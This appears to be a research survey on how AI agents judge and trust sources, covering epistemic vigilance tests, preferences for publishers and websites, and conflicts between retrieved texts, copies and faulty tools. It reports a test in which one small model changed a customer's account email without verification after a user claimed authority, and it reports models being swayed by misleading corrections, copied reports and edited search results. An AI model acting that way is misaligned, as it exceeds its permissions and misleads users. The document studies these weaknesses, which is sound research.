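With enough checks, an agent's initial trust in a source hardly matters, but after only ten, the trusting agent still overrates a source that is no more accurate than a coin toss.

A source's track record can justify taking its word only if the record covers the same kind of question and someone has found the correct answers. An agent can't learn the maximum dose of citalopram by waiting, as it could learn whether a predicted eclipse happened. But a developer can test each tool on a few hundred drugs, compare the results with approved labels and give the agent each tool's record.

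### Is a database a witness?

A thermometer reading isn't testimony, because nobody asserts it. A response from the drug-label database is partly a reading and partly testimony. A program generates the count of matching records, but the sentence that gives 40 mg as the maximum is a company's assertion, which the program has copied.

The two parts fail in different ways. The company may have filed a mistaken label, which depends on its competence and honesty. The program may also return the wrong record, or the agent may misread the right one, and neither error reflects on the company's honesty. In Kim and Huang's finance test, for example, Claude misread a record by taking a correct figure from the wrong year.

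Hume's standard covers both parts, since it depends only on how often such outputs have matched the facts. Reid's and Burge's defaults are harder to apply to a thermometer, which has neither an inclination to tell the truth nor a rational mind. Answers from other language models are the hardest to classify, because they read like assertions but it is doubtful whether anyone vouches for them. It is safest to treat such a model as an instrument and trust it as far as its record justifies.

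Whether an agent can be warranted in taking a source's word depends on what warrant requires. If it requires beliefs and understanding, as Burge's account seems to, whether any language model qualifies is an open question. If it requires only a reliable way of accepting true claims and rejecting false ones, an agent can have it. Lackey's condition, that the hearer have reasons to trust the source, falls somewhere in between. An agent can usually state such a reason, but that reason may not be what determined its answer.

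For the user, the agent is another link in the chain, and Goldman's formula applies with the web page as X and the agent as Y. An agent that repeats whatever it finds, true or false, is a non-discriminating reflector, so its answer gives the user no more reason to believe the 40 mg figure than the page did. An agent's answer adds to that reason only if the agent is more likely to pass on a true claim than a false one.

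### Vigilance in people and models

Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010) introduced the term "epistemic vigilance" for people's ability to avoid being misinformed by others. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) describes vigilance toward the source, which means judging whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and vigilance toward the content, which means judging whether the message fits with what the hearer already knows. A vigilant hearer accepts claims that survive scrutiny, so vigilance is not the same as distrust. If the hearer's vigilance works, trusting by default is less gullible than Fricker feared.

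Basta and colleagues tested whether seven language models could tell a correction from an attempt to mislead them. They first found questions that each model consistently got right and others that it consistently got wrong. A simulated user then disagreed with the model's answer, in the same words in both cases, so the user was wrong about the first group and right about the second. The researchers measured how well a model told the two apart with a score from signal detection theory:

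$$d'=z(\text{hits})-z(\text{false alarms})$$

Hits are the share of conversations with a correct user in which the model gave in, and false alarms are the same share for conversations with a user who was wrong. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A model that gives in equally often in both cases scores 0. One that gives in to 80% of users who are right and 20% of those who are wrong scores about 1.7.

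Only the two newest models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, did well, with scores between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong, so it would have looked excellent if the score had counted only how often a model accepted a valid correction.

In some conversations, the user cited a textbook without giving its contents. These citations made five of the seven models more likely to give in than plain disagreement did, and made four of them worse at telling whether the user was right. A model that could spot invented textbooks should have done better with citations, because the textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. More forceful wording had little effect on most models. The GPT-6 models gave in less often when the wording was more forceful,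 which fits Hume's advice to be suspicious of witnesses who insist too strongly.

The models did much better when they had a clear rule about which source to trust. In a second test, each acted as a customer-support agent that was allowed to change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven, including Llama, never made the change without that confirmation. Ministral 3B did so in 36% of the unverified conversations in which the user claimed authority. So a model that is easily talked out of an answer won't necessarily break a rule. In both tests, though, the pressure came from the user, and models may treat a user's claims differently from claims on a web page.

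Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested vigilance toward a speaker's motives. They compared models with a mathematical account of how a rational listener would reason, which *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) develops. In this account, a speaker tends to give advice that has a high value of

$$R_{\text{joint}}=\lambda R_L+(1-\lambda)R_S$$

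where R_L is what the listener gains if they follow the advice, R_S is what the speaker gains, and λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for a selfless one. Suppose a bad product would cost the listener $50 and earn the speaker a $100 commission. For a close friend with λ = 0.9, recommending it is worth −35, so the friend will probably keep quiet. For a salesperson with λ = 0.5, it is worth +25. The friend's recommendation is therefore good evidence that the product isn't bad, and the salesperson's is weak evidence.

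In simple written scenarios, where speakers differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they stood to gain, the models were quite vigilant. The judgments of models without extended reasoning correlated with the rational account at above 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Reasoning models did worse, at 0.32 to 0.72. But when Wu and colleagues used 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, the correlation fell below 0.2, partly because other details distracted the models from the speaker's motives. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Even so, simple test cases may overstate an agent's vigilance, since the pages it reads are more like the videos.

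Vigilance toward content has a similar weakness. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of a number, such as the share of customers a company retains. One source disagreed with the rest and described a sound method. In some versions, that source also gave an impossible statistic, a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. For a share near 75%, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide.

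When the researchers showed each of the six models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat, though, adding impossible statistics to a sound method increased the dissenting source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did, across the models. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the dissenter), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones, averaged over three subjects. GPT-5.4 scored 0.48 and 0.58.

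The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the review prompt told the models to look for errors, and under that prompt they also criticized valid claims. But some models noticed the problem in the chat and relied on the source anyway. In one case, three sources put the figure at around 82% and an analyst put it at 49%, with an impossibly narrow interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning, but still gave the analyst significant weight and estimated 52% to 55%.

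Pradhan and Goley also examined the internal activity of two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. They trained simple classifiers to tell valid statistics from impossible ones in one subject, then tested them on another. The classifiers scored 0.87 and 0.88 on average (0.5 is chance) when the model had read the claim alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 when it had read the same claim among several sources, as an agent comparing search results nearly always does.

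## Which publishers and websites do agents favor?

Every search result an agent reads comes with a name, such as a publisher or a web address, which the agent may treat as a clue to quality. An agent has a source preference if it selects or believes items from one source over equally good items from another. Researchers have looked for such preferences by keeping the text the same and changing the name, or by letting agents search the real web and comparing equally good results.

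### The same text under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) used the first method on 12 models from six developers. In each trial, a model chose between two items with different sources and nearly the same content. The news items were two AI-written versions of one story, and the model had to pick the one that better met journalistic standards. The research items were two paraphrases of one paper's title and abstract, and the model had to pick one for a university reading list. In the shopping trials, the product, price and description were identical and only the shop differed. Every pair of sources appeared equally often, so a source whose name made no difference would be chosen in half of its trials.

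Source names strongly affected some models' choices and hardly affected others'. One measure of this effect is the standard deviation of the sources' win rates, which is 0 if every source wins equally often. For US news outlets, it was 18 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 4 for a small DeepSeek model. For shops, it was 18 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 20 for Microsoft's Phi-4, but below 7 for the other ten models. A low figure doesn't always mean that a model judged the items fairly, because a strong bias toward items in certain positions would also produce one.

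Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources similarly. Khan and colleagues suggest that the rankings are similar because the models learned from much of the same web text. Later training also affects preferences, since two models built on the same version of Llama had clearly different ones.

The models had to pick one of the two items, which can make a preference look stronger than it is. A model with only a slight preference for one outlet may still pick it every time, so a win rate of 90% shows that the preference is consistent, but not that it would outweigh a large difference in quality.

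### Context and credentials

Some of these preferences depend sensibly on the subject, not just on how famous the name is. Agents chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of its trials when the papers were about medicine, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. They chose the electronics chain Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

Models did not always prefer the source that best matched the subject. For papers on computational linguistics, they ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a workshop on machine translation. News outlets' win rates varied less with the topic, perhaps because most outlets cover many subjects.

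Khan and colleagues also replaced the sources' names with credentials. The models consistently favored journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Some models favored outlets with more social media followers, while others favored outlets with fewer. This disagreement is not obviously a mistake, because a large following is weak evidence of accuracy. Models also often weighted an outlet's age differently depending on whether the text gave its age in years or its founding year, which is harder to defend because both state the same fact.

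Models can also fail to recognize a source under another name. GPT-4.1 nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it saw the full name, but only 53% when it saw the outlet's X account name, @apfactcheck, and 51% when it saw that account's web address. The outlet's own website address did not cause the same drop. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could also pass for a trusted source by choosing a similar name.

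When models don't recognize the names, they have to rely on other information. In a separate test with real Amazon data, they chose among mostly little-known sellers of the same product. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave more weight to price than other models did, and Mistral Nemo gave more weight to ratings and customer feedback. Customer feedback is close to what Goldman called a track record, so in this respect an unfamiliar name may even help an agent judge well.

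### News outlets and political slant

Khan and colleagues tested models on real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects coverage of the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. For each event, a model picked one of three articles for publication. The researchers showed the outlets' names, hid them, or swapped them between articles.

Most of the larger models favored articles from left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles they chose. They chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles appeared under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Models also tended to pass over right-leaning articles because of their content.

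*Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) examines which article a model cites when it answers a question. The researchers wrote 1,340 questions about events in 2024. For each question, the model received one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, and had to answer from them and cite only one. In one example, CNN Business and Fox Business both reported that the US economy had added 216,000 jobs. GPT-4o cited the CNN article. When the researchers swapped the labels, it cited the Fox article, now labeled CNN.

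They measured the tilt in citations with an index:

$$\text{CPI}=\frac{L-R}{L+R}\times 100$$

L and R are the numbers of citations to articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. The index is 0 for an even split and 100 if a model cites only left-leaning outlets. In the swapped condition, L still counts citations to articles that left-leaning outlets wrote, even though those articles carry the names of right-leaning outlets.

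| Model | Correct names | No names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 |

The tilt toward left-leaning outlets is consistent but small. The highest index, 10.6, means that 55% of citations went to left-leaning outlets and 45% to right-leaning ones.

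The table also lets us roughly separate the effect of the name from that of the article. The two effects are in the same direction when the names are correct and in opposite directions when they are swapped, so half the difference between those two columns is the effect of the name, and half their sum is the effect of the article. For Llama, the name accounts for 5.7 points and the article for 1.0. For GPT-4o, the figures are 3.2 and 5.9, so the paper's title is true of all five models except GPT-4o.

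The wording of the question had a larger effect than either. GPT-4o's index rose to 24.4 when Dai and colleagues generated the questions from only the left-leaning article, and fell to −6.7 when they used only the right-leaning one. A question written from one article will usually fit that article better. With the questions from right-leaning articles, GPT-4o mini and Llama also cited those articles more under their own outlets' names than under left-leaning ones, so these two models' preference for left-leaning names is not fixed.

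GPT-4o correctly identified whether an article came from the left or the right 64% of the time from the text alone, and almost 100% of the time from the outlet's name alone. Six conventional retrieval programs, which rank articles by how well they match the question, had index values between −2.8 and 1.6. The tilt therefore seems to arise mainly when a language model picks from the results, rather than when a search program fetches them.

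Two other papers suggest the same. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an outlet's name affects how models judge an article's slant and summarize it. In *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), models most often cited the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN, and rarely Fox News or the New York Post. The second result is weaker evidence because the models often cited outlets outside the ten under study, which made up 99.4% of Gemini's citations.

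A preference for left-leaning outlets may reflect their quality rather than their politics. In Khan and colleagues' set of outlets, the left-leaning group included the Associated Press and Bloomberg, and the right-leaning group included Breitbart News and the Epoch Times. A model that selected outlets only by journalistic standards, which the prompt asked about, might well favor the left-leaning group. To separate politics from quality, a study would need to measure each outlet's accuracy, which neither of the two AllSides studies did.

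Familiarity doesn't seem to explain the preferences either. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for documents that mentioned both an outlet and the phrase "journalistic standards". The models ranked Fox News low and CNN and the BBC high, even though Fox News appeared in more of these documents. But the count doesn't distinguish praise from criticism, so the models could have learned their preferences from the content of those documents.

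### Measuring preferences in real searches

In an ordinary search, different websites offer different items, so an agent may choose a website because its items are better or because they appear first. Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to account for both in *Source Preference in the Wild*. They gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. Each agent wrote its own query, received up to ten results from a live web search, and selected as many as it thought suited the request. It saw each result's title, text snippet and web address, but couldn't open the page.

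The measurement has four steps.

1. **Check each result against the request.** A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, such as "machine washable" or "under $50". It saw the title and snippet with the website's name removed. Its judgments agreed with those of human annotators 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.
2. **Match results from different websites.** Two results for the same request form a pair if they meet exactly the same requirements.
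3. **Rotate the list.** As in Blankenstein and colleagues' tests of tools, each result appears once in every position. The researchers can then compare how the agent treated result A in first place with how it treated result B in first place, and so on down the list.
4. **Turn the comparisons into a score.** If the agent selected only A, A's website wins. If it selected both or neither, the comparison is a tie.

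Simply counting wins would be unfair, because websites face different opponents. A hotel site that appears mostly alongside Facebook posts would win often without being a favorite. Song and colleagues therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to the rating systems for chess players. It gives each website a rating β that takes the strength of its opponents into account. For websites A and B, the chances of the three outcomes are in the proportions

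$$\underbrace{e^{\beta_A}}_{\text{only A}}:\underbrace{e^{\beta_B}}_{\text{only B}}:\underbrace{\nu\,e^{(\beta_A+\beta_B)/2}}_{\text{tie}}$$

where ν sets how common ties are. An average website has a rating of 0. The preference score of a website with rating β is its chance of winning against an average one, minus its chance of losing:

$$\tau=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{e^{\beta}+1+\nu\,e^{\beta/2}}$$

For example, if β is 0.4 and ν is 2, the website wins 30% of its comparisons with an average website, loses 20% and ties the rest, so its score is +10 percentage points.

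Rotating the list also rules out the search engine's ranking as an explanation, which Anthropic's report on content farms could not do.

### Which websites won

Song and colleagues looked most closely at the four websites that appeared most often in each kind of search. Agents had a statistically significant preference for or against the website in 110 of the 144 combinations of 12 models and 12 websites. The median score was +15 points for favored websites and −18 for avoided ones.

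| Search | Website | Lowest score among 12 models | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Amazon | −6 | +27 |
| Products | Walmart | +11 | +25 |
| Products | eBay | −18 | +23 |
| Products | Target | 0 | +12 |
| Hotels | Tripadvisor | −14 | +5 |
| Hotels | Facebook | −52 | −19 |
| Hotels | Expedia | −21 | −3 |
| Hotels | Booking.com | +6 | +21 |
| Papers | arXiv | +16 | +34 |
| Papers | ScienceDirect | −1 | +18 |
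| Papers | OpenReview | +1 | +29 |
| Papers | Medium | −26 | −5 |

The models largely agreed. Amazon and eBay were the only websites of these that some models favored and others avoided, and only GPT-5.4 nano avoided them.

Some of the largest scores have an ordinary explanation. A Facebook post that mentions a hotel with a sea view can meet the same requirements as a booking page, but a traveler can't reserve a room through it. The matching in step 2 doesn't account for this difference, so avoiding Facebook may just be good judgment. The comparison between Booking.com and Expedia is more informative because both sell hotel rooms, yet their scores have opposite signs.

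Strong preferences are also less common outside the websites that appear most often. In hotel searches, GPT-5.6 Luna had a significant preference for or against only 12 of the 209 websites with a rating. Many of the others appeared too rarely for the test to detect a preference.

Song and colleagues then compared pairs of results in which the better one met every requirement the other did, plus one more. They counted only cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two. The agent selected the worse result 19% of the time when neither website was favored or avoided. That rose to 68% when the worse result came from a favored website and the better one from an avoided website, and fell to 2% when these were reversed. These figures are medians across models and kinds of search.

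The 68% probably overstates how much the names matter. The researchers used the same searches to identify favorite websites and to count how often those websites beat better matches, so an attractive listing could raise its website's score and also be counted as one of those wins. The judge also counted a requirement as unmet if the snippet didn't mention it, so some of the "worse" results may have met every requirement on the full page. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 68% to 2%.

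### Hiding and swapping the names

The preferences described so far could come from differences in the listings, such as better titles or clearer snippets, rather than from the websites' names. To test this, Song and colleagues repeated the searches with 11 of the models, removing the web addresses and replacing the websites' names in the text with "the website". When they put this information back, the scores of favored websites rose by 5.8 points on average and those of avoided websites fell by 5.9. For nine of the models, the web address alone accounted for over 80% of the change.

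These shifts are real but modest compared with typical scores of +15 and −18 for the most frequent websites. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures cover different websites, but it suggests that much of the preference remains when the names are removed. Agents may be responding to the style of the listings or the type of page, or they may recognize a website from its writing.

A second experiment isolated the effect of the website's name more cleanly. The researchers paired results that met the same requirements, one from a favored website and one from an avoided one, and swapped their web addresses without changing the rest of the text. The agent had to choose one result from each pair. If the address made no difference, the agent would choose each result equally often under either address.

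In product searches, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the item with the favored address 63% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick did so 82% of the time. The effect was smaller for papers, at 54% to 61%, and for hotels, at 51% to 62%. For three models, the hotel result was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The address alone therefore influences the choice, most strongly in shopping. However, as in Khan and colleagues' trials, the agent had to choose between items of similar quality, where even a slight preference can decide the outcome.

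### What the agent can't see

Agents sometimes explained their choices by guessing at information the listing left out. In one case, a user wanted a *Star Wars* shirt for under $50, and neither listing gave a price. The agent picked Walmart's listing over eBay's, citing "typical Walmart pricing". In another case, the agent picked a rug from Home Depot, saying that site was more likely to show a clear price.

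Song and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the same suitable price to both products. The table shows how often five models chose the item from the favored website.

| Model | Price missing | Same price added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% |

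The preference fell in every model. Guesses about price seem to explain much of the preference in the two small models, Tulu and Llama 3.1. The other three kept most of it, so they were also responding to something else.

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. In Khan and colleagues' trials, where the products were identical and the price was always given, the model barely distinguished between shops. This fits the idea that it uses the shop's name to make up for missing information. It may also have relied on the order of the items when nothing else separated them.

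### Fair evidence or a shortcut

An agent that chooses by the source's name may be using fair evidence. When a shopper can't see an item's price, return policy or condition, the shop is a reasonable basis for guessing them. Across the 20 websites that each model saw most, those with higher preference scores also tended to offer results that met more of the user's requirements. The correlation was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers (1 is a perfect correlation).

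An agent can even be right to choose the result that looks worse. Suppose a user wants a shirt for under $50, and an eBay listing shows one for $40 while a Walmart listing shows no price. Suppose also, with made-up numbers, that 85% of such eBay items arrive as described, compared with 98% of Walmart's, and that 90% of Walmart's shirts of this kind cost under $50. The Walmart shirt then has an 88% chance (0.98 × 0.90) of being what the user asked for, and the eBay shirt has an 85% chance, so the agent should pick the Walmart shirt. If only 80% of Walmart's shirts cost under $50, its chance falls to 78%, and the agent should pick the eBay shirt.

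The same habit becomes a shortcut when an agent gives the name more weight than something it can read for itself. If the user asked for a machine-washable shirt and a listing rules out machine washing, the shop's reputation can't make up for that. In a separate training experiment, Song and colleagues showed that models can learn such a shortcut. A made-up shop usually had the better product during training, and the models still favored it when the products were equally good.

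Swapping the names can't distinguish between these two readings, because an agent will choose the item labeled Walmart whether it treats the name as honest evidence or follows it blindly. Adding the price makes a better test, but it still leaves out other things a shop's name might indicate, such as delivery or returns. To settle the question, researchers would have to determine which items met the request and check whether relying on the name led agents to better or worse choices. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences they found are desirable.

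Dai and colleagues found that removing outlets' names reduced the political tilt in citations, but they advise against it because the names help to separate reputable journalism from unverified claims. An agent that couldn't see names would have no easy way to tell the FDA's notice about citalopram from a forum post that gives a different dose.

Most of these choices also have little to do with belief. An agent can prefer Booking.com without accepting any claim about a hotel. The searches for papers are more relevant, but the agents were looking for papers on a topic, not deciding whether the findings were true. The website arXiv appeared most often in those searches, and all 12 models favored it. Researchers can post papers there before other experts have reviewed them. Many of the requests seem to have been about machine learning, and arXiv is a good place to find recent work in that field,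 so the preference shows little about whether the agents would trust an unreviewed paper over a reviewed one.

Even in the news studies, favoring one source often didn't change the facts reported. CNN Business and Fox Business gave the same number of new jobs, so the reader got the right figure whichever one the model cited. But if one source gives 40 mg as the maximum dose of citalopram and another gives 60 mg, the dose the user is told could depend on which source the agent prefers.

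## What does an agent accept when its sources disagree?

An agent looking up the maximum dose of citalopram could find 40 mg in the FDA's notice and 60 mg on an old web page. This is a knowledge conflict between two retrieved texts. A retrieved text can also contradict the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, and one of these two sources would contradict whichever limit the model remembers. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists a third kind of conflict, in which a model's own memory is inconsistent and it answers the same question differently when the wording changes. This could happen with citalopram because a model may have learned both limits in training.

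Early research on conflicting texts examined what makes a text convincing. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) looked at relevance and style. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) point out in *Whose Facts Win?* that the earlier study did not look at whom a text came from, and they test the effect of the source in their own experiments.

### Invented facts from invented sources

A test with real facts and real publishers is hard to interpret, because the model may have already learned the answer or a preference for the publisher. Schuster and colleagues therefore invented both the facts and the publishers. They started from fictional people, buildings, products and other entities, and changed one detail at a time, such as a person's profession or a building's capacity, to create 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. Without source names, models picked the altered version about as often as the original,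 so the two were equally plausible.

The sources were government agencies and newspapers in invented places, people with common American names, and social media users with handles like "@GrantedMortal7505". The researchers tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model saw the two versions as tables and had to pick answer A or B. Its preference score is

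$$\text{SP}=P(A\mid\text{sources named})-P(A\mid\text{no sources named})$$

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If that rises to 65% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, the score is +15 points. Subtracting the original 50% removes any preference the model has for the fact itself, and showing every pair in both orders controls for position bias. The score uses the model's probabilities instead of counting its picks, so a slight preference produces a small score, unlike in Khan and colleagues' trials.

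The models' rankings were largely the same, with government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government and newspapers to either individuals or social media users. All 13 also tended to prefer newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

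This ranking is a sensible default for facts an official registry would record, such as a birth date or a building's capacity, but it would be a poor universal rule. For example, Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

The source a model rates as more credible isn't always the one it favors when sources conflict. When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, most models showed the same preference as when resolving conflicts, but more strongly. In 38 of 195 comparisons, however, the two preferences were opposite.

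The models also rarely declined to answer. In one version of the test, they could choose "Can't be answered", which was the only justified response when two equally plausible tables had no sources. Seven of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 3%, and only Qwen2.5 32B put it above 50%. Adding sources made little difference for most models. An agent that behaved this way would give the user a single dose without mentioning that its sources disagreed.

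### The same table twice

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency, the source the models trusted most, against social media users, whom the models trusted least. They gave the social media version extra support in three ways. The table shows the average shift in the models' preferences.

| Support for the social media version | What it adds as evidence | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | Nothing | 30.0 points |
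| Two users, each with an identical table | A second source | 33.9 points |
| The same two users, named above a single table | A second source | 6.2 points |

Goldman's formula shows that a copy adds no evidence, so the first shift should have been zero. Instead, it was 30 points, even though the same user had only supplied the same table again. A shift that large would be right if a model were undecided between two answers and an independent source that is correct 80% of the time supported one of them.

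The other two rows contain the same information, so they should have had the same effect. Instead, preferences shifted by 34 points with two separate tables and by 6 with a merged one. Neither layout showed whether the second user had checked the fact separately, so that uncertainty doesn't justify the difference. Seeing the table again mattered about five times as much as learning that another person supported it. All 13 models favored social media over the government after seeing two separate tables, but kept their original preference when the tables were merged.

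Repeating a table with no source could even make models favor it over a named source. All 13 models showed this bias initially, though prompts and further training reduced it. The models are from older families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3) and answered without reasoning first, so the size of the effect may differ in current agents.

### Copies, rewrites and separate reports

Copies are common in the material that agents read. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. The true share is higher, because the sample left out many of the matching articles. Most copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or licensed content.

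Four models then judged 80 false claims about invented people. For each claim, the models read one or more reports from invented outlets and decided whether the claim was true.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
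| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The models had no way to know that the claims were false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so accepting a claim was not in itself a mistake. Their mistake was letting word-for-word copies of a report raise their acceptance rate, from 6% to 71% in one case and from 21% to 90% in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, since its rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance. But it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, and anyone with a language model can reword an article in seconds.

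The last column shows the results when the models were given a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The note had no effect on the two smaller models. It had too large an effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected every claim, true or false. Its acceptance rate should have returned to 64%, the rate for one report.

Models can do much better when the text states where each report comes from. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models short scenarios in which messengers passed on records from original observers. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 percentage points. Having a second messenger pass on the same record changed them by about 6 points, but switching that messenger to a separate original record changed them by 59. The same switch changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. These results are close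 to what the rule on copies requires.

An agent reading search results rarely gets such a clear account of which sources relied on which. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) also points out that whether sources are independent depends on the claim. Two articles on citalopram could take the dose limit from the same FDA notice but report separate interviews about side effects. They would count as one source on the dose limit and two on the side effects.

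Many reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out how much three agreeing reports from one source are worth, depending on how strongly their errors are correlated:

| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth of three agreeing reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 independent reports |
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 |
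| 1 (copies) | 1 |

In one experiment, models received sets of reports and were told how the reports depended on each other, so each answer had an exactly correct probability. When the reports' errors were uncorrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without help. An instruction to count each source only once made both of them worse, because they followed it and threw away good evidence. The smaller GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction less closely and improved. The strongest models can evidently calculate these probabilities when they know how the reports are related.

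### Knowing which source is better

An agent may also have information showing that one source has the better record and still not use it. Zhang and colleagues had two sources contradict each other. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the records and kept everything else the same. A model that always chose the source with the better record would reverse every choice, a change of 100 points.

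| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could nearly always identify the better record, but the difference in quality did not affect Qwen3.8-27B's choices and barely affected GPT-5.4's. Asking a model which source is more reliable therefore does little to predict which one it will accept. Other cues had more influence on some models. For example, GPT-5.4's choices depended heavily on which event happened later and on whether the evidence was independent.

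### Retrieved text against memory

Early research on conflicts between text and memory raised the concern that models relied too heavily on memory. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that models often kept to memorized facts even when the text they were given contradicted them. Newer experiments mostly find the opposite problem, that models accept the text too readily. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) distinguishes compliance, in which retrieved text simply overrides what the model knows, from resolution, in which the model detects the contradiction and decides between the two.

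In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 418 factual questions and a live web search, and edited the search results to contain a wrong answer. Agents repeated the wrong answer 68.0% of the time when it was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. They repeated it 36.9% of the time when it was an invented name or an implausible number, and 12.6% of the time when it was unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the chancellor.

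These figures include questions the models couldn't have answered alone. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, a plausible wrong result changed their answer 56.4% of the time. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after a search. Four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) did better on a smaller set of 90 questions. After seeing a wrong answer, they repeated it 49% to 59% of the time overall, and 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

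Believing search results is generally a reasonable policy. Six of the models averaged about 53% accuracy from memory and 94% with unedited results. By a rough calculation, an agent that always followed the search results would beat one that always relied on memory as long as the results were right more than 56% of the time (0.53/0.94). The researchers had also edited everything in the results that bore on the answer, so the agent had little except its own memory to check them against.

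The models gave way to search results almost equally on every kind of fact, which is harder to defend. A search result is a good reason to abandon a remembered answer that may be out of date, but a much weaker one when the answer can't have changed. The models abandoned correct answers for plausible wrong results 54% of the time for facts that never change and 56% for facts that change quickly. For citalopram, this tendency helps a model that remembers 60 mg and finds the current label, but hurts one that remembers 40 mg and finds an old web page.

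### Faulty tools

Yang and colleagues also tested tools that people tend to trust more than a web search. One was a code executor, which runs programs the agent writes. The agents had to solve single arithmetic problems, and the researchers changed every number in the program's output. In the milder version, they changed each number by a factor of up to two and often reversed its sign. On their own, the models solved 85% of the problems. With the faulty tool, they gave one of its wrong numbers as their answer 35.5% of the time overall, and 33.5% of the time on problems they had solved without it. Four GPT models abandoned about half or more of their correct answers.

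Agents were less likely to accept a wrong number when it was implausible. They accepted it 56% of the time when it had the right sign and 15% when the sign was reversed. Acceptance also varied by model, with Muse Glimmer accepting only 5% of the wrong numbers.

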